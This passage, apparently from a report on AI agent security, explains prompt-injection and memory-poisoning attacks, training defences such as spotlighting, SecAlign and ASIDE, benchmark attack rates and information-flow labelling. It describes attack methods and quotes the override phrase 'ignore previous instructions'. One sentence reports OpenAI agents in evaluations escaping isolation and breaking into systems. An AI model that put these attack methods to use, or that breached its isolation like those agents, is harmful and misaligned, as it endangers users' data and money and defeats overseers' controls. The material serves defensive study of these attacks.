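A program may not need to persuade the agent if it can pose as the user. Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, has nine built-in tasks that start with a click. Manifold Security found that it did not check whether the click came from the user, according to Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026). Another extension could fake the click with six lines of code and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The attacking extension had to be able to run scripts on Anthropic's website, and by default the user still had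 to approve the task, according to The Hacker News (2026). Anthropic had responded to an earlier flaw by limiting outside programs to a fixed list of tasks. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) notes that this did not restrict which programs could request those tasks.

Agents can also communicate through storage that nobody intended as a channel. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents in internal evaluations used shared infrastructure to get around their isolation and broke into systems at Hugging Face and OpenAI.

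### Rules for stored context

**Each memory entry should keep a record of its origin.** In Louck's *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026), software records an entry's origin when saving it, based on the channel the text arrived on and never on its wording. Louck checked a formal model of such a system by computer and found that without this record, an attacker could use outside text to authorise a consequential action. Under the usual label rule, a summary takes the label of its least trusted source. The Acme note would count as outside email, however official it sounded. The assistant could use it to answer a question about Acme, but not to waive a purchase order. A defence of this type in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* allowed no unauthorised actions in any reported test and still let confirmed high-risk actions through.

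Using the recorded origin only to rank search results works less well. Karunanidhi's software scored each memory roughly like this:

score = w × similarity to the question + v × trust in the source

A false entry from outside ranks above a true one from a trusted source if its similarity advantage exceeds v/w times the difference in trust. With the original settings, this threshold was 0.175. Wording the false entries like the expected question gave them an advantage of 0.32, so the defence had no measurable effect. A larger v raised the threshold to about 0.54. In a store where most outside content was harmless, the higher threshold increased accuracy under attack from 32% to 70%. But when the true answers also came from outside, the search found none of them, and accuracy fell to 4%. The invoice assistant would have this problem, because suppliers send their terms by email. Karunanidhi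 suggests reserving a limited number of places for outside content instead of lowering its score, but has not built this.

If each user has a **separate memory**, a planted entry affects only one person and cannot reveal another's work. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists this isolation among the standard defences. Facts that everyone needs, such as suppliers' bank details, can go in a common store that only named staff may edit.

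An agent should need a person's approval to save memories that could affect money, access or standing rules. The person should see the exact wording and origin of each memory, since a model under an attacker's influence may describe it misleadingly. People who have to approve every trivial note will soon stop reading them, so it is better to restrict what else the agent may save. Dash and colleagues recommend precise limits of this kind instead of a general instruction to save anything important.

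**Stored memories can have an expiry date.** For example, a note on a supplier's payment terms could lapse after 90 days unless someone confirms it. Expiry limits how long a planted note lasts, and it also removes legitimate notes that have gone out of date. It does not prevent an attack, because a planted note can do damage in the next session.

**Software can pin a tool description** by storing the approved text and comparing it with what the server sends each time. If they differ, the agent keeps using the approved text, or stops using the tool, until someone reviews the change. Microsoft recommends reviewing such changes as strictly as changes to the system prompt. At the average rate PromptArmor observed, a company with 20 connectors would have about nine rewritten descriptions to review in six weeks, which seems manageable. The same method works for skills and instruction files, and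 a log of the changes helps later audits. Pinning does not cover the program behind the description, so a server can still start returning false bank details without changing its description.

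## Training models to rank sources, and how well it works

Pinning and approval rules keep some bad text out of the context. But an assistant that handles email still has to read messages from strangers, and it must give them less weight than the operator's rules. Since 2024, researchers have tried to teach models to do this, first by changing how untrusted text looks and later by changing the model itself. The best models now resist nearly all the attacks in standard tests, but the published rates are easy to misread.

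### What the training aims at

OpenAI's rules rank sources strictly, from the company's own fixed rules down to tool outputs and quoted text, which have no authority. Anthropic's constitution gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to operators, then to users, but treats this order as approximate. An operator can restrict what Claude does for users but cannot make Claude work against them. For example, Claude should always be willing to tell users what it cannot help with, so that they can look for help elsewhere.

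A strict ranking is easier to train, because a program can generate two conflicting instructions and label the one the model should follow. With Anthropic's approach, a person or another model has to judge whether an answer struck the right balance. The two policies hardly differ on indirect prompt injection, since both give an email no authority of its own.

### Spotlighting

Spotlighting alters the untrusted text and leaves the model unchanged. Hines and colleagues at Microsoft described it in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). Software transforms each untrusted block before adding it to the context. The system prompt describes the transformation and tells the model never to follow instructions in transformed text. The table shows the three versions the team tried, applied to a line from an invoice.

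| Version | What the model reads | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | `<<Amount due: 480>>` | An attacker who knows the closing marker can type it and carry on outside |
| Datamarking | `Amount^due:^480` | It alters text in which spacing matters, such as code |
| Encoding (here Base64) | `QW1vdW50IGR1ZTogNDgw` | Weaker models misread it |

Delimiting marks only the two ends of a block, so the model has to track whether the text is still inside it. Datamarking puts a marker between every two words in the block. Encoding goes further, because an instruction in Base64 doesn't look like one until the model decodes it. In tests on OpenAI's GPT models, spotlighting cut the success rate of a set of injections from more than 50% to less than 2%.

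Google uses a form of spotlighting in Gemini, as The Hacker News' *Google Adds Multi-Layered Defenses to Secure GenAI from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) explains. It inserts special markers into untrusted data, such as emails, to steer the model away from following any instructions in it. Google combines this with filters, user confirmation and further training, partly because attackers can adapt and make such basic measures ineffective.

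Spotlighting marks data so that a model can recognise it more easily, but it relies solely on a sentence in the system prompt to stop the model from following instructions in the marked text, and models do not always follow their system prompts.

### Training on conflicting instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank its sources. They put system messages first, user messages second, and the model's own outputs and tool results below those. They fine-tuned the model on two kinds of example.

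In one kind of example, the lower-ranking instruction is compatible with the higher one, and the model should follow both. The researchers split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts and placed them at different levels. The system message might ask for a poem, and the user message might ask for Spanish and 20 lines. The correct answer is the one a model would give to the original request.

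In the other kind, the instructions conflict. The researchers added an instruction that the model should ignore, and used the answer the model would have given without it as the correct one. For example, a summary of a web page that contains an injection should match a summary of the same page without it. They treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as one to ignore.

The largest gain was in resistance to system prompt extraction, which improved by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks improved by over 30% even though the training data contained none, so the model had learned something more general than the attacks it was trained on. It also refused some harmless requests that resembled attacks.

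Treating every instruction in a tool result as an attack makes training simple, but it excludes the delegation that OpenAI's later rules allow. Delegation is much harder to turn into training examples, because the model may need to follow an instruction in a tool result for one user request and ignore the same instruction in the same result for another.

### StruQ and SecAlign

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024), short for structured queries, combines training with software that puts the developer's instruction and the untrusted data into separate sections, marked with tokens reserved for this purpose. A filter deletes anything in the data that imitates these tokens, so an attacker cannot close the data section early, as they could with delimiting.

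They then fine-tuned a model to obey only the instruction section. They started with ordinary examples, each containing an instruction, some data and a good answer. They added a second instruction to the data in some examples but kept the original answer as the target. The model learned to ignore almost all handwritten attacks, but attacks that used the model's own internal calculations to search for effective strings still often worked.

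*SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) uses the same separation of instruction and data but also shows the model what not to do. Each example contains an attacked input and two answers. The good answer responds to the developer's instruction, and the bad one responds to the attacker's. Training uses a standard method called direct preference optimisation, which minimises

loss = −ln σ( β [ ln(p(good) / p₀(good)) − ln(p(bad) / p₀(bad)) ] )

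Here p is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, p₀ is the probability it gave before training, β sets how strongly the changes count, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If β is 0.1, doubling the probability of the good answer lowers the loss only to 0.66. If the bad answer also becomes 1,000 times less likely, the loss falls to 0.38. StruQ's training rewards only the good answer, so it does much less to directly lower the probability of the bad one.

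SecAlign reduced the success rates of the attacks tested, including some far more sophisticated than those in its training data, to below 10%. But as described earlier, later work found that a SecAlign model replied to more emails that falsely claimed authority than an ordinary model did, and that a trained attacker nearly always beat Meta-SecAlign, a later version. *AutoPI* (2026) cites SecAlign, which trains on just two simple types of attack, as an example of narrow training that passed the tests of its time.

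### ASIDE

StruQ and SecAlign mark the boundaries of the data, but each word inside still enters the model as the same vector it would have had in an instruction. Zverev and colleagues, who also developed the SEP test, changed this in *ASIDE* (2025). Their method rotates the vector of every data token by 90 degrees before the first layer. It takes the numbers in a vector two at a time and replaces each pair as follows:

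(a, b) → (−b, a)

Rotating the pair (3, 1) by 90 degrees gives (−1, 3). The length stays the same, and the dot product of the two vectors is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. The word "pay" therefore has one vector in the operator's rules and a different one in an email. The rotation is fixed, so it adds no parameters to the model.

A model that hasn't been trained on rotated vectors cannot use them well, so Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned small open models with the rotation switched on, using ordinary instructions and data that contained no attacks. These models had clearly better separation scores than models fine-tuned the same way without the rotation, with little loss of utility. They were also more resistant to prompt injection.

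Unlike spotlighting, ASIDE uses a label that an attacker can't forge. Software applies the rotation to everything in the email, including any text that imitates a system prompt, and nothing an attacker types can undo it. But the model's later layers still learn from training how to respond to a rotated instruction, so the attacker can look for wording that the model obeys anyway. The software also has to know which tokens are data, and its two categories, instructions and data, don't suit an installation guide that the user has told the agent to follow.

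### Training against an automated attacker

All these methods need examples of attacks, and people write them too slowly to cover much ground. AI companies now train a second model to attack the first. *PIPETTE* (2026), a study of this kind of training, borrows the name "purple-teaming" from cybersecurity, where an attacking red team and a defending blue team work together. The procedure has four steps:

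1. Pair a user's task, such as summarising an inbox, with an attacker's goal, such as forwarding a password.
2. Have the attacking model write an injection and place it in the material that the agent reads.
3. Run the agent. If it carries out the attacker's goal, reward the attacking model and save the injection.
4. Train the agent on the saved injections, with a reward of 1 if it completes the user's task and resists the attack, and 0 otherwise.

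The reward in the last step requires both outcomes because an agent could otherwise avoid every attack by doing nothing.

OpenAI trained Astra against its attacking model, GPT-Red, to make Astra better at resisting malicious instructions while keeping it able to complete legitimate tasks, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In OpenAI's own tests, Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. GPT-Red also generated the attacks in these tests, so they measure how well Astra resists the kind of attacker it trained against. Tests by outsiders give a better idea of how well it resists other attackers.

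### How well current models resist known attacks

Most companies now use attacks collected by the security company Gray Swan. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a public competition in which participants tried to make AI agents do something harmful through content the agents were reading. An attack counted only if the agent also hid the harmful action from its user. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models. About 8,600 attempts succeeded, roughly 3%, and every model failed at least some of the time.

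Gray Swan then built a benchmark from the attacks in a new round with 28 scenarios. It covers coding, tool use, and controlling a computer through its screen, and the attacks aim at irreversible harm such as leaking private data or sending money. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, gives results on 1,130 of these attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. Against Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The 15-attempt rate was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two other versions of GPT-5.6 did worse, at 30.4% and 43.9%, so closely related models can differ a lot.

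Attacks on GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time with its safeguards on. This is not directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%, because OpenAI reported results on a larger set of 1,810 attacks. The attack success rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0% on the smaller set and 27.0% on the larger one, which suggests that the larger set is harder, although the two tests may also have used different safeguards.

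In December 2026, Gray Swan launched a public tracker that compares how well models from many companies resist attacks. iAfrica reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. Anthropic's models were close behind. Attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which anyone can download and run, succeeded 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company that chooses an open model to keep its invoices on its own computers may therefore get much weaker resistance to attacks, and it has to supply any safeguards itself.

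Independent figures like these are valuable because companies choose what to publish about their own models. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi judged Argon's resistance to prompt injection to be world class but complained that it was often impossible to tell what the scores in Google's 217-page safety report meant.

The best models have improved quickly. In November 2025, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, succeeded about one time in twenty with a single attempt and about one time in three with ten attempts on an older Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic has since stopped reporting that benchmark because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. But as recently as February 2026, an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 through a computer's screen succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt, according to VentureBeat. Within 200 attempts, it succeeded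 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

At 0.2% per attempt, the earlier formula for independent attempts puts the chance of at least one success in 15 at

1 − (1 − 0.002)^15 = 0.030, or 3.0%

The measured figure for Opus 5 was 2.0%. Other models in Anthropic's results also have this gap, and it is larger for the weaker ones.

| Model | One attempt | 15 attempts, if independent | 15 attempts, measured |
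|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% |

Differences between scenarios explain the gap. Suppose a model had one weak scenario among the 28, in which 5.6% of attempts succeeded, and never failed in the other 27. Its average for one attempt would be 5.6% / 28 = 0.2%, like Opus 5's. An attacker with 15 attempts would succeed in the weak scenario 58% of the time, which averages 2.1% across all 28. Successes are concentrated in scenarios where the model has already failed, so the average rises more slowly than the formula predicts.

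Another of Anthropic's tests shows this pattern clearly. Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan, attacked Opus 5 through a computer's screen in 14 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. With step-by-step reasoning on and no added safeguards, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. All the successes were in one scenario, so the success rate was about 7.5% there and zero in the other 13.

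A low average may therefore mean that a company's assistant is almost immune, or that it has exactly the weakness an attacker needs. An attacker who knows which tasks are weak will focus on those. The company can find out how vulnerable its assistant is only by testing its own system, with its own prompt and tools.

Results also vary by task. Shade succeeded in 0.45% of its attempts against Claude Mythos 5 in coding tasks, but professional attackers succeeded 29.7% of the time when the same model controlled a web browser. The two tests used different attackers and numbers of attempts, but the wide gap is a good reason not to rely on coding results when buying a browser agent.

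### What zero successes can show

The browser test in Anthropic's report used 129 scenarios kept out of training, with attacks from professional red-teamers and ten attempts at each scenario. The table gives the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded, with step-by-step reasoning on. "Safeguards" here means Anthropic's auto mode, which scans incoming content for injections and uses a separate classifier to block dangerous actions.

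| Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Without safeguards, Opus 5 was far more robust than Opus 4.8. But Mythos 5 failed in more than half of the scenarios without safeguards and, like Opus 5, in none with them, so zero failures with safeguards on is weak evidence of how well a model has learned to rank its sources. The Decoder's headline suggested that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in browsers, although the article noted that the zero applies only with auto mode on.

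Nor does zero in a test mean that the true rate is zero. Suppose attacks really succeed in a share p of all scenarios. The chance of seeing none in 129 independent scenarios is (1 − p)^129. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that the test cannot rule out at the usual 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) = 0.023, or 2.3%

A useful shortcut for estimating the upper limit on the failure rate is to divide 3 by the number of scenarios. The ten attempts at each scenario share the same page, task and tools, so they aren't independent. Dividing by all 1,290 attempts would therefore make the limit too low, at about 0.23%. To bring the limit below 0.1% with this method, Anthropic would need about 3,000 independent scenarios without a failure.

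The calculation also assumes that the scenarios resemble what the product will encounter in use, and no formula can correct for a kind of attack that the scenarios leave out.

### Why fixed sets of attacks overstate security

Real attackers can adapt to a defence, but a company that tests a model on a fixed set of attacks does not test for this. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including spotlighting, with attacks designed for each one. In an adaptive attack of this kind, the attacker runs candidate texts against the defended model, scores how close each came to the goal, writes variations on the best ones and repeats the process. The researchers produced the variations in several ways, including with reinforcement learning and human attackers. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against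 most of the defences, though the attack success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero.

The original tests were not necessarily dishonest, but attacks written before a defence existed could not target its weak points. A fixed set of attacks also becomes less useful as companies train new models on similar ones, because a model can learn to recognise those attacks without learning to rank its sources. Anthropic warns that fixed benchmarks can give a false sense of security, which applies to its own result of 0.2%.

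*AutoPI* also points out that an average over a fixed set of attacks can't show whether a model is vulnerable to a technique the set leaves out, or whether that vulnerability has been fixed. Training has the same problem. In one experiment that *AutoPI* cites, researchers added automatically generated attacks to a model's training, but the attacks clustered around two templates. Afterwards, the success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. When Anthropic trained a model to recognise injections in tool results, early versions became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user had pasted in, apparently because they had learned to associate injections only with tool results.

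Adaptive tests can overstate how often real attacks would succeed. Anthropic's attackers could practise on the same scenarios used for scoring and had up to 200 attempts at each. A fraudster who emails the invoice assistant usually cannot see its system prompt, learns little from a failed attempt and risks being noticed. These obstacles shrink if the assistant runs on an open model, because the fraudster can practise on a private copy without limit.

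### When more attacks gave a weaker defence

*PIPETTE*, published in November 2026, tested whether a model's defences steadily improve when an automated attacker finds more successful injections to train it on. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology compared two existing attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. They ran both against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. They then trained one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies with three attacks that were not in their training data.

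| Attack tool | Practice tasks broken | Successful attacks collected | Worst result after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%) |
| RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 11 of 40 tasks (27.5%) |

The tool that found more attacks produced the weaker defence. The researchers attribute this at least partly to repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it keeps using it, and a model trained on thousands of versions of one trick learns to resist that trick. Both tools are rewarded for variety, but the reward measures differences in wording. RL-Hammer's creators had noticed their tool earning it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

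Forty tasks is a small test, and chance alone would produce a gap this large between two equally good defences roughly one time in ten. The researchers also chose tasks that simple attacks had already broken on the unprotected model, so the percentages don't indicate how well the defences would work in ordinary use. The result is more convincing because the tool with more attacks also gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups. It shows that the number of successful attacks is a poor measure of how much a model can learn from them, but not that extra data is harmful in itself.

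Their own system, also called PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacking model a bonus for using a new one. It then trains the agent to check, before each action, whether that action serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks on AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks mentioned earlier, succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers that rewrote their injections for about 250 rounds still succeeded on up to 4 of the 40 difficult tasks. The researchers used a small model to write these attacks, and they expect that attackers with a larger budget might do better.

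The agent also remained useful. The trained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, compared with 61.86% before training. Under one type of attack, it still finished the user's task 58.10% of the time. An agent with the detector PromptGuard in front of it finished only 16.19% of the time, because the detector removed whole documents, including information the agent needed. PromptGuard blocked slightly more of those attacks, so it would look better in a comparison of attack success rates alone.

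The large AI companies appear to have drawn the same lesson about variety. According to *AutoPI*, Google DeepMind rewards its attacking model for finding fundamentally different forms of manipulation rather than new wordings, and OpenAI requires its attacking model to avoid settling on a single style. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warned at the launch of the company's tracker that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. This is the role confusion described earlier, but older training data may not include this form of it.

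### Whether a low rate is low enough

These results are good evidence that training can do a lot to reduce prompt injection. Within a year, the best models went from failing one attempt in twenty to failing about one in five hundred on a newer test. The gains hold against both fixed attacks and adaptive attackers. In Anthropic's coding test, for example, Shade's success rate fell from 7.03% against Opus 4.8 to 0.56% against Opus 5, with reasoning on and no safeguards.

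The pessimistic reading is that none of these rates is a guarantee, as expected from the argument about forged boundaries, and that attacks are easy to repeat. Suppose a fraudster sends the same malicious invoice to 1,000 companies whose assistants each have an independent 0.2% chance of obeying it. On average two companies pay, and the chance that at least one pays is 86%. Each company receives only one of these invoices, so none sees anything unusual. If the assistants all run on the same model, their failures are probably not independent, so the fraudster may get no payments from one wording and hundreds from another.

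Both readings are correct, and which one matters depends on how much harm a failure can do. One failure in 500 attacks is probably tolerable in an assistant that drafts replies for a person to check, but not in one that can send £50,000 without anyone checking.

All these tests measure how often a model obeys an instruction it should have ignored. A model that never did so could still accept the false invoice, which contains no instruction.

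## Classifying inputs by origin, trust and secrecy

A false invoice can look exactly like a genuine one, so nobody can reliably classify it by reading it. But software can record that the invoice came by email from outside the company, and the sender can't change that record by wording the invoice differently. Information-flow control builds on such records. It labels each piece of data, tracks the labels as the data moves, and blocks flows that the company's policy forbids.

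### Why wording is a poor basis for classification

David C warns developers to be wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because attackers can rephrase an attack in endless ways. Some defences record where text came from but still rely on its wording to detect attacks. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (Ul Alam, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that records whether each part of a request came from the system prompt, the developer, the user or a retrieved document. It then searches the lower-ranking parts for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". It intercepted all 100 attacks in the researchers' own test set and none of the 50 harmless requests. But the search could miss a fraudster's polite message giving new bank details, because it would contain none of those phrases.

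A label based on origin also covers content that a text filter can't read. Bhattarai and Vu describe an attacker who puts a forbidden request in an image and sends it with an innocent message. The filter checks only the message, while the model reads both. Software that labels everything from this sender gives the image the same label as the message.

To meet Bhattarai and Vu's condition of unforgeability, software outside the model has to attach and verify the label. In the invoice assistant, the mailbox tool would label whatever it returns as outside email. If an email contains a line supposedly from the finance department, that line is still labeled as outside email. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes how to do this with the Model Context Protocol. The tool puts the labels in a metadata field next to its result, and the software that runs the agent reads them there.

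Showing the model the labels may help it plan, but the policy check must not depend on what the model reports about them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts the labels, and the code that updates and enforces them, among the parts that must work correctly for a system to be secure. If the mailbox tool mislabels outside messages as internal, every later check will let them through as internal.

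### The two parts of a label

Each label has an integrity part, which records who could have written or altered the data, and a confidentiality part, which records who may see it. In the simplest version, each part has two values, so there are four possible labels.

| Label | Example | May it direct a payment? | May it go to outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted, public | The company's published payment terms | Yes | Yes |
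| Trusted, secret | The company's cash forecast | Yes | No |
| Untrusted, public | A supplier's web page | No | Yes |
| Untrusted, secret | A price offer that a supplier emailed in confidence | No | No |

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) arranges these labels in a lattice, here meaning an ordered set in which any two members have a least upper bound, the lowest member at or above both. Higher labels are more restricted, with "trusted, public" at the bottom and "untrusted, secret" at the top. "Trusted, secret" and "untrusted, public" are in between, and neither is above the other, because the first restricts who may see the data and the second restricts what the data may direct. Their least upper bound is "untrusted, secret", so if a model combines the cash forecast with a supplier's web page, the result has to keep both restrictions.

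Real systems often need more than two values. Confidentiality can be a list of the people who may read the data, and integrity a list of those who could have written it. GitHub's agent workflows use five levels of integrity, described in GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*. The level depends on the author's relationship to the project and on whether a maintainer has vetted the item. A comment from a stranger ranks low, but code from the same person ranks highest once a maintainer has merged it into the main branch.

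Each workflow sets a minimum level, and the software removes anything below it before the model reads the rest. GitHub sets the default minimum for public projects to "approved", which admits content from the project's owners, members and collaborators. Private projects have no default filter, and everything in them counts as approved. If an employee pastes a stranger's email into a private project, the email gets the same level as the employee's own words.

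### How labels spread

Since any block may have affected the output, the propagation rule is:

integrity(output) = the lowest integrity of any block in the context

readers(output) = the people who may read every block in the context

Microsoft illustrates the second line with an example that involves no attacker. An office assistant answers email for a user called Alex. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who may not see the numbers yet, has written to ask about them. Alex and Priya may read the first email, and Alex and Marco the second, so only Alex may read a reply based on both. The software therefore stops the assistant from sending that reply to Marco on its own, because the assistant might otherwise reveal the numbers by trying to help. If Priya had copied Marco in on her email, the assistant could have sent the reply automatically.

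Costa and colleagues' system checks two policies before each tool call. An action with real consequences, such as a payment, is allowed only if all the data that influenced it is trusted. A message can be sent only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents.

The table applies both policies to the invoice assistant. The company has approved and pinned the tool descriptions, so it treats them as trusted, along with the system prompt and the clerk's request. For simplicity, we assume none of these contains secrets. After reading Acme's invoice, the assistant opens the cash forecast to choose a payment date.

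| What the model reads | Label of that block | Label of the whole context afterwards | May it pay? | May it write to Acme? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, tool descriptions and request | Trusted; anyone may read | Trusted; anyone may read | Yes | Yes |
| Acme's email | Untrusted; accounts team and Acme | Untrusted; accounts team and Acme | No | Yes |
| Cash forecast | Trusted; accounts team | Untrusted; accounts team | No | No |

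Once the model has read the email, the software blocks every payment, whether the invoice is genuine or false, so it doesn't have to recognise the fraud. But the assistant can no longer do the job the company built it for. Reading a trusted file afterwards doesn't lift the block, because the email is still in the context.

The memory note from last week makes the problem worse because it also counts as outside email. If the software loads the note at the start of each session, the assistant will already be unable to make payments when the clerk types the first request.

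### Label explosion

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion. After a few steps, every piece of data carries the restrictions of every other, and the labels no longer distinguish anything. Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, includes this kind of tracking as an experimental feature. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (Microsoft, 2026) lists the problem among the feature's limitations. One untrusted item makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops it.

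Dividing the work among several agents slows the spread, because an agent that never sees the email keeps its trusted label. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured how much this helps. Without using a language model, they simulated tasks of 20 linked tool calls, some of which returned sensitive data. Any agent that handled sensitive data, even just to pass it on, was restricted from then on.

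With five agents and four sensitive calls, the share of restricted calls was about 5 percentage points higher than in the ideal layout when a central coordinator routed messages, and about 3 points higher when the agents formed a ring. Direct links between all the agents matched the ideal layout, because no agent had to relay another's secrets. Using more agents reduced the spread of restrictions further, but n agents have n(n − 1)/2 direct links to monitor, or 10 links for 5 agents and 190 for 20. Keeping the sensitive calls with particular agents also helped. Even the ideal layout left many calls restricted, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need controlled ways to relax labels.

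### Finer labels and typed fields

Software can label smaller pieces of data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests using existing boundaries, such as messages, roles and the web origin of a text. Labels can also apply to single fields. A mail server can authenticate a sender's address, for example, while the body of the email remains untrusted. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) labelled a website's own buttons and menus as trusted and its users' posts as untrusted.

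Finer labels are useful only if the model doesn't read all the pieces. So when a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the context has, FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, stores the data in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. Without reading the hidden text, the model can still have a tool forward it, or send a question about it to a second model that has no tools. The main model can also open the variable itself, but then the whole context takes on the variable's label.

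A system can restrict the second model's answer to a type. Costa and colleagues rank types by how much information they can hold, from a yes or no, through a choice from a fixed list, to free text. A policy might let an untrusted yes or no affect an action, since it gives an attacker control over at most one bit. For example, the main model could ask the second model whether an email contains an invoice, and plan its next step from the answer without seeing the email.

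Extracting a typed field works well against injected instructions but poorly against false facts. An eight-digit account number holds at most log₂(10⁸), or about 27 bits, which is too little for a persuasive instruction. But a fraudster can still redirect a payment by supplying a different account number.

### Endorsement and declassification

The company could endorse emailed account numbers, so that they count as trusted for a payment, by checking them against a supplier register that outsiders can't edit:

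1. The second model extracts the supplier's name and the account number from the email.
2. Ordinary code looks up the supplier in the register and compares the two account numbers.
3. If they match, the software marks the number as trusted for this payment only.
4. If they differ, the payment waits until someone has phoned the supplier on a number already on file.

Ordinary code makes the comparison, so no wording in the email can make a wrong account number match. But the check doesn't show that the company owes the money, so a false invoice with Acme's real account number would pass, and the company would pay Acme for goods it never ordered. To prevent that, the company also has to match the amount to a purchase order.

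A register also hinders payments to new suppliers. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a strict list of permitted payees on a small set of banking tasks. When there was no attack, the list reduced task completion from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. Both models already resisted the attacks without the list, so in this test it reduced task completion with no measurable benefit. However, those attacks injected instructions, and a false invoice would be a better test of a payee list.

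People can endorse data too. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with a list of ten tasks, each of which needs a trusted context. The user can approve ten separate actions or endorse the email once. A single endorsement saves nine interruptions but covers everything in the email, including any instruction the user overlooked. GitHub lets maintainers endorse an issue by adding a label or, with an optional setting, a thumbs-up. In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prefer a narrower approval that covers one tool call with its exact arguments and leaves the data's labels unchanged, so the agent can't reuse approval of one payment for another.

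Declassification relaxes the confidentiality part of a label. Acme may reasonably want to know when it will be paid, but the assistant took that date from the secret cash forecast. A rule could release only the date. An injected instruction could trigger the release, so Costa and colleagues discuss robust declassification, which permits a release only when the context is trusted.

Microsoft's sample policy allows a chat message if the context is trusted or if everyone in the channel may read the content. Otherwise, the software asks the user whether to send it and lists the people who would gain access. The policy treats any release from a trusted context as intentional. This is fair with respect to attackers, but a model can also misunderstand its user and send a secret to the wrong channel. Kolluri and colleagues left declassification out of their system. They argue that the decision to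 release private data depends heavily on the situation, so the user should approve each message instead.

### What labels do for security, and what they cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. The researchers had labelled as untrusted every field that an attack in the benchmark used, so the result shows only that enforcement works when the labels are right, not how often a company would label its data correctly. They also didn't count attacks that altered a text, such as a summary, without breaking a policy.

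The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Email and files | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |

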